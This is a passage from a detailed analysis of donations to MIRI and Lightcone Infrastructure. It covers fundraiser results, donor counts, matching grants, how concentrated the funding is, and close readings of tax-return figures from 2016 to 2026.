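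| December 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | $6,996 | 43% |
| Winter 2018 | $951,817 | 348 | $2,735 | 17% |
| December 2019 | $601,120 | Over 259 | Under $2,321 | 13% |

The totals are approximate. For 2016, MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) gives the figures above, while MIRI elsewhere counted $589,248 from 251 donors. Gifts also kept arriving after that campaign closed about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target, and they made up the difference by 22 December.

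Apart from 2017, the average stayed between about $2,300 and $2,700. The fundraisers' share of yearly donations still fell, because Open Philanthropy's grants grew while the fundraisers did not. MIRI's 2019 fundraiser brought in slightly less than its summer 2015 fundraiser, but its total contributions in 2019 were almost three times those in 2015.

An average gives little idea of what a typical donor gave. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) breaks down the December 2017 total:

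- Buterin gave $763,970 by this count ($1,000 less than in the later annual review), or 31% of the money.
- Calderon gave $367,575 and the poker players matched $300,000, together 27%.
- BERI gave $100,000 and Marius van Voorden $59,251, together 6%.
- Another 42 donors gave between $5,000 and $50,000 each, for a total of $631,595, or 25%.
- Another 75 gave between $500 and $5,000 each, for a total of $113,556, or 5%.

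That leaves about 235 of the 358 donors, nearly all of whom must have given less than $500. The median gift was therefore under $500, although the average was almost $7,000. Even at $500 each, these 235 donors would have supplied only about $118,000, less than 5% of the total. Five sources provided 64% of the campaign's money.

The 2018 total includes matching grants, which made up about 37% of it, or some $350,000, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). The poker players' matching campaign contributed $229,000, or 24% of the total. Two people, Aaron Merchak and Martin Crowley, provided much of the matching money for MIRI. If the 348 donors do not include the matching funders, they gave an average of about $1,700 of their own money, well below the $2,735 in the table.

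One of that year's matching schemes gives some evidence that MIRI had a broad donor base. WeTrust, a cryptocurrency company, divided a pool of money among 18 charities using a formula that gave heavy weight to the number of separate donors. MIRI attracted 64 qualifying donations, compared with 22 for the runner-up, and received over 91% of the pool. Its lead may partly reflect supporters who were unusually keen on a scheme that used cryptocurrency and an experimental formula.

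The 2019 campaign raised 60% of its $1M goal. MIRI received no gift above $100,000 and only two above $50,000. It wrote that one to four large donors strongly affect the result of each fundraiser. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* suggests several other reasons for the shortfall, without claiming to know which mattered most. Cryptocurrency prices were lower than in 2017. MIRI also kept much of its research private, and several donors had told it that they disagreed with this policy or could no longer judge the work. Some people who had taken well-paid jobs in order to donate had left to work directly on the problems they cared about.

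The 2019 donor count is a minimum because MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one. It had significantly more anonymous donors that year than before, perhaps because of new privacy laws, so part of the apparent fall from 348 donors to 259 may reflect people who asked to be anonymous. The amount raised also fell, and donor anonymity does not affect that figure.

### The years without a fundraiser

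In a late 2024 update, MIRI said it had not run a fundraiser since 2019 because it had received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and had a smaller research programme. It began scaling back its technical research in late 2020 and reconsidered its strategy over the next two years, so its costs fell just after its income peaked. It planned a fundraiser for 2024 but postponed it because it spent less than expected that year and its investments did well.

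Donations to MIRI fell sharply when it wasn't running a fundraising campaign. It received $3.4M from 2022 to 2024, which covered 18% of its spending and was less than it received in 2019 alone. The drop is weak evidence that supporters had lost interest, because MIRI wasn't asking them for money and its public accounts showed that it had plenty.

The two versions of *Top Contributors* roughly show which named donors kept giving. Between November 2021 and April 2026, Open Philanthropy's total rose by $1.17M, Tallinn's by $546,000 and the Long-Term Future Fund's by $110,000. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other technologies, added $162,000, and Blake Borgeson, a member of MIRI's board, added $160,000. The totals for Buterin and BERI did not change.

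Open Philanthropy's increase equals about a fifth of MIRI's contributions for 2022–2025. Some of it may have been for AI Impacts or other projects that MIRI hosted.

MIRI gained few new donors in these years. Its count of everyone who had ever contributed rose from 4,596 in November 2021 to 4,813 in April 2026, an increase of 217. MIRI counted 195 new donors in the December 2025 fundraiser, which leaves about 22 for the rest of the period. The real number could be higher, because MIRI groups anonymous donors together and its lifetime count differs between copies of the list, with another 2026 copy giving 4,872.

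By the end of 2024, MIRI therefore had little recent evidence of how many people would support it. It had also changed what it was asking them to fund, and wrote that it did not know how many of the funders who supported its technical research in 2019 would be interested in its communications and policy work.

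## MIRI's 2025 fundraiser and the large gifts of 2026

MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser brought in $1.80M from about 350 donors and a $1.6M match from SFF, together a little over half of its $6M goal. Early in 2026 two more donors gave $12.9M, including $10M from Moskovitz. His gift was about 61% of the $16.3M total, and the 350 donors gave about 11%.

### The goal and the result

MIRI set a fundraising goal of $6M to bring its reserves to two years of spending, or $16M at its median budget for 2026. It expected to finish 2025 with $10M if it received no more donations. It asked donors for $4.4M and counted on SFF's match for the rest. It also set a stretch target of $10M, which would have required $8.4M from donors.

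The fundraiser reached 57% of its $6M target, but that figure includes the match. Donors themselves gave only 41% of the $4.4M that MIRI had asked them for.

Most of the money came in the last week. MIRI received $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on 31 December, the last day donations could be matched. By the end of 30 December, donors had given about $1.22M, so nearly $0.4M of the matching funds was still unclaimed.

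MIRI calls its 2025 fundraiser its largest ever, which is true if matching money is included, since the previous record was $2.50M in December 2017. Without matching money, the 2017 campaign was larger, at about $2.2M from 358 donors. Cryptocurrency prices may explain part of the difference, as they were high in late 2017, when Buterin alone gave more than $760,000, and fell during much of the last quarter of 2025. MIRI thinks the fall may have reduced gifts from donors who hold cryptocurrency.

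### Returning and new donors

MIRI published how many donors were returning and how many were new, along with each group's share of the money. The amounts and averages below are calculated from those figures.

| Group | Donors | Share of the money | Amount | Average per donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | 62% | $1.12M | $7,210 |
| New | 195 | 38% | $0.68M | $3,510 |
| All | 350 | 100% | $1.80M | $5,150 |

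MIRI rounded the percentages, so the two group averages could be off by about $60.

On average, returning donors gave about twice as much as new ones. The published figures are consistent with people starting with a smaller gift and giving more once they trust a charity, but also with a few wealthy long-term supporters pulling up the average.

At least 259 donors gave in December 2019, but only 155 people who had given in any earlier year gave again in December 2025. So roughly 100 or more of the 2019 donors did not return. People's incomes and interests change over six years, so this is weak evidence that they disliked MIRI's shift to communications and policy work. MIRI also attracted 195 first-time donors, more than half of the total.

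Compared with 2019, the amount raised tripled while the number of donors grew by at most 35%. Larger gifts therefore account for most of the growth.

Donors gave $5,150 on average, but at least six in seven gave less than that. About 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more and about 300 gave less, so the median gift was under $5,000.

The median was probably far lower. MIRI has not published a full breakdown for 2025, but as a rough comparison, donors who gave less than $5,000 to its December 2017 campaign averaged under $1,000 each. If the same was true in 2025, the 300 smaller donors gave at most $300,000, and the other 50 gave at least $1.5M, or about $30,000 each. That would be at least 83% of the money.

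That estimate depends on the two campaigns being alike. The 2025 figures alone show only that the top 50 donors gave at least about $300,000, or 17% of the total, because 300 people giving just under $5,000 each could have supplied the other $1.5M.

### How large a "small" donation could be

MIRI attributes the $1.80M to "small donors" in one place and to "individual supporters" in another. It has not published the size of the largest gift. A $100,000 gift is small compared with Moskovitz's giving but equals a hundred gifts of $1,000.

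MIRI received $514,853 in direct donations before 25 December, $705,157 between 25 and 30 December, and $582,427 on the 31st. No single gift could therefore have been larger than $705,157, or 39% of the direct donations, though a person who gave more than once could have given more in total.

MIRI thanked 18 of the 50 or so larger donors by name, and its lists of top contributors limit what those 18 can have given. The lists show lifetime totals, so a donor's gift in December 2025 can't be larger than the increase between MIRI's list of November 2021 and MIRI's list of April 2026. (For donors missing from the older list, the limit is their whole lifetime total.)

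- Blake Borgeson's total rose by $160,000.
- Richard Schwall's rose by $100,000.
- Edwin Evans's rose by about $75,000.
- None of the other 15 can have given more than about $43,000.

All 18 together gave at most $587,000, or 33% of the direct donations, so at least two-thirds came from people MIRI did not name. The named donors probably gave less than these limits, because the increases cover more than four years and include matching money. Borgeson and Evans are also on MIRI's board, so some of the fundraiser's largest gifts may have come from people who help run the organisation.

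These limits depend on how promptly MIRI updates its donor list. The April 2026 version is dated one day after MIRI last updated the fundraiser total, which suggests it should include the December gifts. But it doesn't include Moskovitz, whose $10M would have ranked second, behind Open Philanthropy. MIRI lists only donors who want recognition, so Moskovitz may have declined to be listed, or MIRI may not yet have added the gift. If MIRI was also slow to add the December gifts, these limits are too low.

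### What counts as one donor

The count of 350 donors is probably too low because MIRI again recorded all anonymous donors as one. If 50 people gave anonymously, the true number was 399 and the average gift was about $4,500. The comparison with 2019 is still reasonably fair unless anonymous giving became much more or less common.

The same practice makes the split between returning and new donors less clear. The two groups add up to 350, so MIRI presumably put its single anonymous entry, with all the money from anonymous donors, in one of them. A large anonymous total would raise that group's average regardless of what the other donors in it gave.

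MIRI's total rose by nearly $200,000 after its first count in January, partly because some employer matches and grants from donor-advised funds arrived late. When a company matches an employee's gift, both are legally donors, but only the employee chose MIRI. MIRI does not say whether it counted employers separately. If it did, its donor count is slightly higher than the number of people who chose to support it.

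### SFF's match

MIRI gives two totals for the fundraiser, $3,402,437 and $3,409,437. The lower one adds a rounded match of $1,600,000 to the direct donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists its award to MIRI as $1,607,000, and using that figure gives exactly the higher total, so the higher total is the better one to use.

SFF's award consisted of a $1,392,000 pledge to match donations dollar for dollar until 31 December 2025 and a $215,000 "speculation grant", a type of early award that SFF makes before a round is complete. MIRI told donors that it would receive the SFF money only if their gifts matched it, which implies that the $215,000 was also conditional. This is consistent with SFF's totals, which include $8.83M in matching pledges and another $0.88M in speculation grants that also depended on matching.

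MIRI's leaders Bourgon and Soares were both evaluators in the SFF round's Main Track, which raises the question of whether they influenced the award. That track recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. Evaluators in a separate Freedom Track recommended the other $1,561,000.

Tallinn paid for the match, and so supplied 47% of the money raised. But MIRI could claim the match only because other people gave, so it is also reasonable to credit the matching money to them, as MIRI does in its list of top contributors. The 350 donors would then account for the whole $3.4M. Counting by source of money is better for measuring concentration, because Tallinn decided whether to offer a match and how large it would be. Crediting the donors is more useful for estimating how much MIRI would have lost if they had not given.

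SFF wants its matching pledges to make the charities it supports more independent and their funding more diverse. The rush of gifts in the last week suggests that the deadline motivated some donors. Many people give in December anyway, so the rush does not show how much donors would have given without a match.

### The two gifts of early 2026

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9M to complete its $6M goal. This was 1.6 times what the 350 donors had given together, and it brought the total to $6.3M. Moskovitz gave $10M soon afterwards.

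The table shows how the concentration changes as each gift is added to the fundraiser.

| Money included | Total | Largest source | Share from the 350 donors | Effective number of donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct donations and SFF's match | $3.41M | SFF, 47% | 53% | 4.1 to 4.5 |
| Also the anonymous $2.9M | $6.31M | Anonymous donor, 46% | 29% | 3.5 to 3.6 |
| Also Moskovitz's $10M | $16.31M | Moskovitz, 61% | 11% | 2.4 |

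The ranges assume that none of the 350 donors gave more than $160,000, the largest increase among the 18 donors MIRI named. The lower end assumes that a few people gave that much and the rest gave very little, and the upper end assumes 350 equal gifts. A single gift of $705,000 would reduce the effective number of donors for the fundraiser alone to about 3.8 if all the other gifts were small.

For the full $16.3M, the calculation is short. Moskovitz gave 61.3%, the anonymous donor 17.8% and SFF 9.9%, for a total of 89%. The sum of the squared shares is

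0.613² + 0.178² + 0.099² = 0.376 + 0.032 + 0.010 ≈ 0.417

before adding the 350 donors, whose squared shares are too small to matter. The effective number of donors is 1/0.417, or 2.4. Even if one person had secretly given the entire $1.80M, it would be 2.3. So the missing details about the smaller gifts, which matter a great deal for the fundraiser alone, have almost no effect on the combined figure.

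This calculation treats Moskovitz, Tallinn (through SFF) and the anonymous donor as three separate people. If the anonymous donor was one of the other two, the funding was more concentrated. Other donations in the same period would lower all these shares slightly. MIRI's half of the $593,000 that Tallinn granted to the Eisenstat Research Program is one example, although it was for a separate project.

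By this measure, MIRI's recent funding is more concentrated than it was in 2020–2024, when the largest donor gave 44% and the effective number was between 3.2 and 3.8. The periods aren't strictly comparable, because donations from a few months around one fundraiser will usually look more concentrated than donations from five years.

Moskovitz's $10M also matters less to MIRI's survival than a 61% share suggests. Without it, the fundraiser and the anonymous gift would still have raised MIRI's expected reserves from $10M to $16.3M, just above its two-year target. Moskovitz's gift brings the reserves to about $26.3M, more than three years of spending at the 2026 budget. MIRI wrote that it could now hire with much more confidence and attempt more ambitious plans.

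### How the gifts divide between the 2025 and 2026 returns

Under accrual accounting, a charity normally records a firm pledge in the year the donor makes it, and a conditional pledge in the year the condition is met. MIRI's 2025 accounts should include the direct donations and the match, because donors had met the matching requirement by 31 December. The $2.9M and the $10M should be in the 2026 accounts. Even if Moskovitz promised the $10M in firm yearly instalments, MIRI would normally record all of it in 2026, as it recorded all of the anonymous cryptocurrency gift in 2021.

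MIRI's audited accounts for 2025 do not fit this division. They show $2,289,956 in contributions and grants for the whole year, $1,119,481 less than the fundraiser alone reportedly raised. At least that much of the $3.41M must therefore be missing from the 2025 figures.

The missing part is most likely the match. In its recap, MIRI wrote that matched donations "will bring" the total to $3.4M, as if the money had not yet arrived. SFF also warns that Tallinn might not complete every recommended grant, so MIRI's accountants may have waited to record this one until it was final. Or they may have recorded some of the late individual gifts in 2026, although MIRI dates those gifts to December 2025.

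If the missing money is the match, each year's return will be misleading on its own. The 350 donors would account for 79% of MIRI's donations in 2025, making its support look unusually broad, and Moskovitz would account for about 70% of the known gifts in 2026. The combined calculation avoids this problem because it does not depend on the year MIRI recorded each gift.

The public support percentage on the 2026 return could also leave out Moskovitz's $10M gift. MIRI apparently excluded its two largest gifts of 2021 from the public support test as unusual grants, and it may do the same with this one. The gift would still be included in the year's contributions.

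### Fundraising since the large gifts

After missing its $6M goal, MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but the two large gifts made that unnecessary. MIRI told supporters in its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), that the donations would help it make "bigger, bolder plans". It asked them to review a documentary about AI and contact their political representatives, but did not ask for money.

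MIRI announced no new fundraiser or large gift on its updates page in autumn 2026, and there was no sign of either by early December. MIRI could still start a fundraiser before the end of the year, since it launched its last one on 1 December.

MIRI has little financial reason to hold another fundraiser. If it spends its median budget of $8M in 2026, it will end the year with about $18M, before any investment gains or new donations. Even if it spends $10M, the upper end of its projections, it will have about $16M left. But MIRI's donations fell sharply the last time it stopped holding fundraisers, and another long break would leave it unclear how many of the 195 new donors would give again.

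## Lightcone's tax return, fundraisers and donor counts

Lightcone has published much less about its donors than MIRI has. It has one public tax return of its own, for 2024, which omits most of the money that funds its work. Grants and large gifts from earlier years suggest that three funders supplied most of its donations in 2022, and that Open Philanthropy gave 35% to 58% of them in 2023. In Lightcone's latest campaign, 69 supporters gave $1.46M through one website. Moskovitz may give about twice that much in 2026.

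### Three legal entities

Habryka set up a separate charity, Lightcone Infrastructure Inc., to take over from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), Lightcone's fiscal sponsor until 2024. The new charity dates from 2022, but its tax return shows it had only $50 at the start of 2024.

Lightcone's growth before then is visible only in CFAR's returns, which ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality* collects.

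| Year | CFAR's contributions | Total assets | Debts and other liabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.62M | $3.36M | $0.94M |
| 2021 | $4.36M | $4.44M | $1.15M |
| 2022 | $11.15M | $26.09M | $21.36M |
| 2023 | $8.49M | $28.00M | $23.60M |

Assets and debts jumped in 2022 because CFAR bought the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel that became Lighthaven. The property cost $16.5M and the renovation about $6M more, according to Habryka's (2024) fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

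CFAR's returns don't separate gifts for Lightcone from gifts for CFAR's own programmes, such as its workshops on reasoning. The total contributions CFAR reported receiving are therefore an upper limit on what donors gave Lightcone through CFAR.

A third entity, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, holds Lighthaven. Lighthaven earned about $1.8M from its clients in 2024, but Lightcone's return for that year shows only $5,000 of earned income and no land or buildings. Most of the staff were also on another payroll. Habryka was still a CFAR employee and took no salary for most of the year, so Lightcone's return lists his pay as $3,000, which covers wages that CFAR billed to the new charity in December.

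Calculating the total that donors gave for Lightcone's work in 2024 would require combining Lightcone's return with CFAR's, then subtracting gifts from CFAR's own donors and any transfers between the two. That isn't yet possible because ProPublica's collection of CFAR's returns ends in 2023.

### Grants and large gifts before 2024

The earliest named grant is also the least certain. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Lightcone Infrastructure* lists $380,000 from SFF in the second half of 2021, funded by Tallinn and received by CFAR. But when Longterm Wiki checked the entry against SFF's records in May 2026, it matched the amount to a 2023 grant to a research laboratory at the University of Chicago.

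Habryka named Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and SFF as the three main funders for these years. He estimated "extremely roughly" that the first two together supplied two-thirds of Lightcone's funding in 2022, which leaves about a third for SFF. If each of the three gave a third, the effective number of donors was 3.

Other figures roughly support this estimate. Open Philanthropy awarded $4.5M for Lightcone in 2022. Lightcone later paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $1.7M, around half of what it had received from FTX, so the original sum was about $3.4M. Together the two funders gave $7.9M, or 71% of CFAR's contributions that year, with 40% coming from Open Philanthropy. Since some of CFAR's donations were for CFAR itself, Open Philanthropy's share of Lightcone's money was probably above 40%, assuming the whole award arrived in 2022.

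FTX's money was also worth much less to Lightcone than the 2022 figures suggest. Legal fees took another 15% of it, about $0.5M, and Habryka spent most of his energy the following year on the dispute. A donor table based on gifts received would still show FTX as one of Lightcone's largest supporters.

For 2023, several individual gifts are known as well.

| Donor | Amount in 2023 | Share of CFAR's contributions |
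|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $2.96M | 35% |
| Vitalik Buterin | $1.00M | 12% |
| Jed McCaleb | $1.00M | 12% |
| Scott Alexander, a blogger | $0.10M | 1% |
| Patrick LaVictoire | $0.05M | 0.6% |

Buterin and McCaleb are the cryptocurrency founders who also made large gifts to MIRI.

These figures put Open Philanthropy's share of Lightcone's money between 35% and 58%. The share is 35% if Lightcone received all of CFAR's $8.49M, the most it could have received, and 58% if it received only the $5.11M in the table. The effective number of donors was between 2.4 and 6.7. These ranges assume that all five gifts went through CFAR and that CFAR recorded them in 2023.

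The range is so wide mainly because the table omits SFF's grants. Most of the $3.4M that the five donors' gifts don't account for could have come from SFF, CFAR's own supporters, or hundreds of people who gave Lightcone small amounts.

Lightcone's budget fell from about $8M a year to about $3M after FTX collapsed and Good Ventures stopped accepting recommendations to fund it. Habryka credits the individuals who donated in 2023 with helping Lightcone survive. Two of them gave $1M each, so Lightcone still relied on a few large gifts after losing its main institutional funders.

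### The 2024 return

Lightcone received $1,572,534 in contributions in 2024 and ended the year with $759,367 in net assets, according to the copy of its return on Siviq. It spent about half of what it received.

Two gifts of publicly traded shares made up $190,217 of the contributions, or 12%. The larger was worth at least half of that, about $95,109, so Lightcone's largest donor gave at least 6% of the contributions. A LessWrong user called drethelin opened Lightcone's fundraiser in late 2024 with $150,000, which would raise this minimum to 9.5% if Lightcone recorded the gift that year. The return gives no useful upper limit on the largest donor's share.

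Lightcone filed a Schedule B, but the public data shows only the word "restricted" for each donor's name, address and amount. The full schedule would be more informative than MIRI's, because a charity that uses the Part III test must list everyone who gave $5,000 or more, regardless of its total contributions. A copy with only the names and addresses removed would show how the larger gifts were distributed.

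No accountant audited, reviewed or compiled Lightcone's financial statements for 2024. Charity Navigator's page *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc* gives no rating because the evaluator lacks the public data it needs.

Habryka was also the only voting member of Lightcone's board in 2024. Matthew Gray and Daniel Kokotajlo joined as independent members in January 2025 and had the chance to review the return by email before Lightcone filed it. Few people outside the organisation could therefore have caught an error, and one figure on the return is hard to explain.

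### How the 509(a)(2) test works

That figure comes from Part III of Schedule A, which applies the public support test in section 509(a)(2) of the US tax code. The test suits charities that charge for their services, because fees as well as gifts can count as public support. A charity must normally get more than a third of its support from the public and no more than a third from investments and unrelated business.

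Part III excludes more of large donors' gifts than MIRI's test, which excludes only the part above the 2% cap. A charity that uses Part III subtracts everything it received from "disqualified persons". These include its directors and senior managers, close relatives of either, and substantial contributors, meaning donors who have given more than $5,000 in total and more than 2% of all the contributions the charity has ever received. The exemptions for governments and publicly supported charities also apply to Part III.

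Parts II and III can give very different public support figures for the same charity. Suppose a charity receives $10M in gifts, including $210,000 from each of fifteen donors. Each donor's total is $10,000 above the Part II cap, so under Part II the charity excludes only $150,000 and reports public support of 98.5%. Under Part III it excludes the whole $3.15M and reports 68.5%. If a charity fills in Part III correctly, a reader can therefore see the total from its large direct donors without guessing how many there were.

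Lightcone's calculation for 2024 went as follows.

1. Contributions of $1,572,534 and earned income of $5,000 made total support of $1,577,534.
2. Money from disqualified persons came to $158,765.
3. Public support was $1,577,534 − $158,765 = $1,418,769, or 90% of the total.

The last percentage doesn't appear on Lightcone's return because a charity in its first five years counts as publicly supported without having to calculate it. Lightcone ticked the box for new charities.

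The threshold for a substantial contributor was 2% of $1,572,534, or $31,451. If the $158,765 figure is right, donors above that threshold, excluding any exempt bodies, gave at most 10% of Lightcone's contributions. The other $1,413,769 would have come from exempt bodies or from people who gave no more than $31,451 each. If no exempt bodies gave, there would have to be at least 45 such people. This would be good evidence of a broad donor base.

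### An unexplained match

However, $158,765, which is supposed to be money Lightcone received from disqualified persons, is also exactly what it granted to Lightcone Rose Garden LLC in 2024. There are at least three possible explanations for the match.

- Whoever prepared the return may have entered the grant on the wrong line. The amount that disqualified persons really gave would then be unknown.
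- A disqualified person may have given $158,765 for Lighthaven, and Lightcone may have passed it on. The figures would then match for a good reason.
- The preparer may have used the Part II method on the gifts of shares. If one person gave all $190,217, subtracting a 2% cap of $31,451 leaves $158,766, which is within two dollars of the reported figure. But it would then be a coincidence that Lightcone granted the same amount to the company.

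The second explanation is harder to accept because the $150,000 donation and the larger gift of shares were both well above the threshold. If they were separate gifts made directly to Lightcone, disqualified persons gave at least $245,109. The reported figure could still be right if the two were the same gift, if one came from an exempt body, or if CFAR received one of them.

The return alone can't settle the question, so the $158,765 is weak evidence about Lightcone's large donors. The full Schedule B or a short explanation from Lightcone could probably settle it.

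### Tallinn's 2024 grant

A grant from Tallinn raises a similar problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $513,500 for Lightcone in its 2024 round, with Tallinn as the funder. That equals 33% of the contributions on Lightcone's return and would make Tallinn the year's largest known donor. But if he had paid it directly to Lightcone in 2024, he would have been a substantial contributor, so the return should show at least $513,500 from disqualified persons.

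The payment may have come later. The round's assessors worked in the second half of 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). A recommendation is not yet a firm pledge, and if Tallinn committed the money in 2025, none of it belongs on the 2024 return.

Tallinn could also have paid through a tax-exempt organization, such as the community foundation where SFF keeps a donor-advised fund. Lightcone would then have included the grant in its contributions and correctly left it out of the figure for disqualified persons. Or CFAR may have received the grant, since it was still paying much of Lightcone's staff. Finally, Lightcone may have received the money directly and mistakenly left it out of the disqualified-persons figure.

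Tallinn may not have paid the full $513,500, because he was withholding half of SFF's recommended grants to Lightcone to recover money he had advanced for the FTX settlement. His payments under this grant could therefore make up anywhere from zero to about a third of the year's contributions.

Lightcone would still qualify as a public charity if it had to subtract both the $513,500 and the $158,765, because its public support would be 57%, above the required one-third.

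No public copy of Lightcone's 2025 return had turned up by early December 2026. It should be more useful than the 2024 return, because by then Lightcone had taken over more of the work that CFAR used to do.

### The 2024–25 fundraiser

Lightcone began its first large public fundraiser in late November 2024, when it had about $200,000 in the bank. It asked for $3M to cover the next twelve months, including two $1M interest payments on Lighthaven. By January 2025 it had raised over $2.1M, about 70% of the goal.

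Habryka (2024) wrote that Lightcone would add donations "from any source" to the amount raised, so this total doesn't measure support from small donors. It could include Tallinn's $513,500, which would be 24% of the total if he paid in full. The opening gift of $150,000 was 7%. Commenters on the appeal who described their own donations gave between $10 and $25,000.

The contributions on Lightcone's 2024 return came to less than $1.6M for the whole year, so at least $0.5M of the $2.1M can't be among them. Some of the difference probably arrived in January. CFAR may have received some of it, and the running total may have included pledges that Lightcone had not yet recorded.

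Shares in private companies may account for another part. Lightcone received some during the fundraiser and expected to sell them in 2025, but its 2024 return lists only publicly traded shares. Lightcone must have received or recorded the private shares later, or another entity received them. Private shares are hard to value before they are sold, so the amount Lightcone reported during the fundraiser could differ from what it eventually received.

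### The 2026 campaign

Lightcone launched its next campaign in late 2025. It needed about $2M to continue its work through 2026 and aimed to raise $3M. If it raised less than $1.4M and had no firm commitments for more, Habryka expected to close the organisation and sell Lighthaven.

Most of the publicly available figures come from Every.org, a donation website that Lightcone Infrastructure recommended to American donors. By March 2026, Lightcone had raised $1,404,191 there from 64 supporters, just more than it needed to survive.

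| Date | Raised on Every.org | Supporters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $1,404,191 | 64 | $21,900 |
| June 2026 | $1,457,155 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 25 August 2026 | $1,458,355 | 69 | $21,100 |

The June figure is from the campaign page, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. By August the campaign had reached 73% of the $2M target on Every.org and 49% of the $3M Lightcone wanted. If SFF's match applied to all of these gifts, it would add about $182,000 at the reduced rate of 12.5%.

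The total rose by $52,964 between March and June, but by only $1,200 between June and late August. The fundraiser gained five new supporters between March and August. If nobody else gave in that period, they averaged about $10,800 each.

The average gift on Every.org was about four times the $5,150 average in MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. A few very large gifts almost certainly explain this, since at least one supporter wrote that they gave only $600 during the year. If one person had given $1M, the other 68 would have averaged about $6,700. Every.org has published only the total and the number of supporters, which isn't enough to calculate the largest donor's share or the effective number of donors.

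The 69 supporters are also a minimum for the whole campaign. Lightcone accepted large cryptocurrency gifts outside Every.org, partly because the site charges 1% on them, and it offered separate routes for tax-deductible gifts from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. No final total or full donor count had turned up by early December 2026.

### Overlapping platforms and recognition lists

Lightcone's separate appeal on Manifund attracted much smaller gifts and raised $82,005 toward a goal of $1M. Twenty of its donors left comments, and the site shows how much each of them gave.

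These twenty gave $16,369, or 20% of the money. Their gifts ranged from $10 to $5,000, with a median of $200. Two people gave $5,000 each, which was 61% of the twenty's total. The median for all donors could be quite different, because people who leave comments may not be typical and the other donors gave four-fifths of the money.

Even in this small group, some donors are hard to classify. Habryka gave $750, and Rafe Kennedy, who helps lead Lightcone, gave $400. Austin Chen gave one of the $5,000 gifts from a Manifund account that held both a $50,000 grantmaking budget and other money he had received. Someone counting donors would have to decide whether to count Chen or the people who funded that budget as the source of the gift.

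The $2.1M from the 2024–25 fundraiser, the $82,005 from Manifund and the $1.46M from Every.org can't reliably be added together. The $2.1M included donations from any source, and the Manifund appeal was open at the same time, so some of the same dollars could be in both totals. The Every.org money belongs to a later campaign. Lightcone's own progress total for that campaign also included SFF's matching money, so it can't be added to SFF's grants either.

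Adding the donor counts would cause a similar error, because many supporters give more than once and in different ways. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave Lightcone $3,250 through CFAR in 2023 and $610 on Manifund, and planned another gift for late 2024 or early 2025. Adding separate counts for CFAR, Manifund and Lightcone could count him three times.

Lightcone's recognition lists are even less suitable for counting donors. In 2024, Lightcone offered people who gave at least $5,000 a place on a public leaderboard, under any name they liked. In 2025, it offered places for gifts above $1,000. This lower threshold meant the leaderboard could grow without any increase in the number of donors. People who gave less or didn't want a place would be missing in both years.

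Lightcone at first commemorated gifts of $1,000 with a plaque on a bench or similar object at Lighthaven, but raised the threshold to $2,000 because it had more interested donors than benches. This demand shows that Lightcone had a fair number of donors at around the $1,000 level, though not how many. Lightcone also named an area of the campus the Drethelin Gardens for the $150,000 gift.

Lightcone has also published the names of thirteen well-informed people who have given to it or strongly recommended giving. They include Yudkowsky and Soares from MIRI, and Kokotajlo from Lightcone's board. The list combines donors with people who only recommended donating, so it can't be used to measure either group.

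### Donations for other people's projects

The total contributions on Lightcone's 2025 tax return will probably be about a third higher than what people gave for its own work. Lightcone received roughly $3.1M for itself that year and about $1M for separate projects that it sponsors. As the legal recipient of both, it would normally report the combined total of about $4.1M.

Fiscal sponsors usually keep 6% to 12% of the money they receive for a project, which helps pay their own staff. Lightcone charges no fee, so none of the $1M was available for LessWrong or Lighthaven.

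The effect on donor shares depends on which gifts a reader counts. Suppose one funder gave $500,000 for Lightcone's own work and another $500,000 for projects it sponsors.

| Gifts counted | Total used | Funder's share |
|---|---|---|
| Gift for Lightcone only | Donations for Lightcone, $3.1M | 16% |
| Gift for Lightcone only | All contributions, $4.1M | 12% |
| Both gifts | All contributions, $4.1M | 24% |
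| Both gifts | Donations for Lightcone, $3.1M | 32% |

The first calculation is the right one for measuring how much Lightcone depends on the funder. The last is wrong for any purpose, but a reader could easily make that mistake by combining Lightcone's fundraising reports with a grant database that lists Lightcone as the receiving charity for both gifts.

This mistake is easy to make with Tallinn's 2025 grants through SFF. The money for sponsored projects included $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, $258,000 for John Wentworth's research and $230,000 for David Lorell's. Some of this money may not have arrived in 2025.

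The 2024 return may already contain some of the same distortion. Lightcone received $54,060 for a two-day workshop on using computer hardware to help govern AI, and had spent none of it by the end of the year. It also sent $170,000 to Europe for research. If donors gave the $170,000 specifically for that research, the two amounts made up 14% of Lightcone's 2024 contributions.

The problem may grow because in 2025 Lightcone took over the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which collects donations and makes grants to others. A large gift to this fund would raise the contributions Lightcone receives without paying for any of Lightcone's existing projects.

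### Tallinn's and Moskovitz's grants in 2026

The largest known awards of 2026 are also from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF names Tallinn and Moskovitz as Lightcone's funders and gives the amounts as "$178,000 +$493,000‡ and $3,011,000". If the names and amounts are in the same order, as they appear to be, Tallinn's part is $178,000 outright and up to $493,000 in matching money, and Moskovitz's is $3,011,000.

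Combining these awards with the Every.org campaign gives a rough estimate of who is paying for Lightcone's work in 2026.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz | $3.01M | 59% |
| 69 supporters on Every.org | $1.46M | 28% |
| Tallinn, with the full match | $0.67M | 13% |
| Total | $5.14M | 100% |

The effective number of donors would be between 2.3 and 2.8, depending on how evenly the 69 supporters gave. This is close to the figure of 2.4 for MIRI's fundraiser and the large gifts that followed it, where Moskovitz gave 61% of the combined total.

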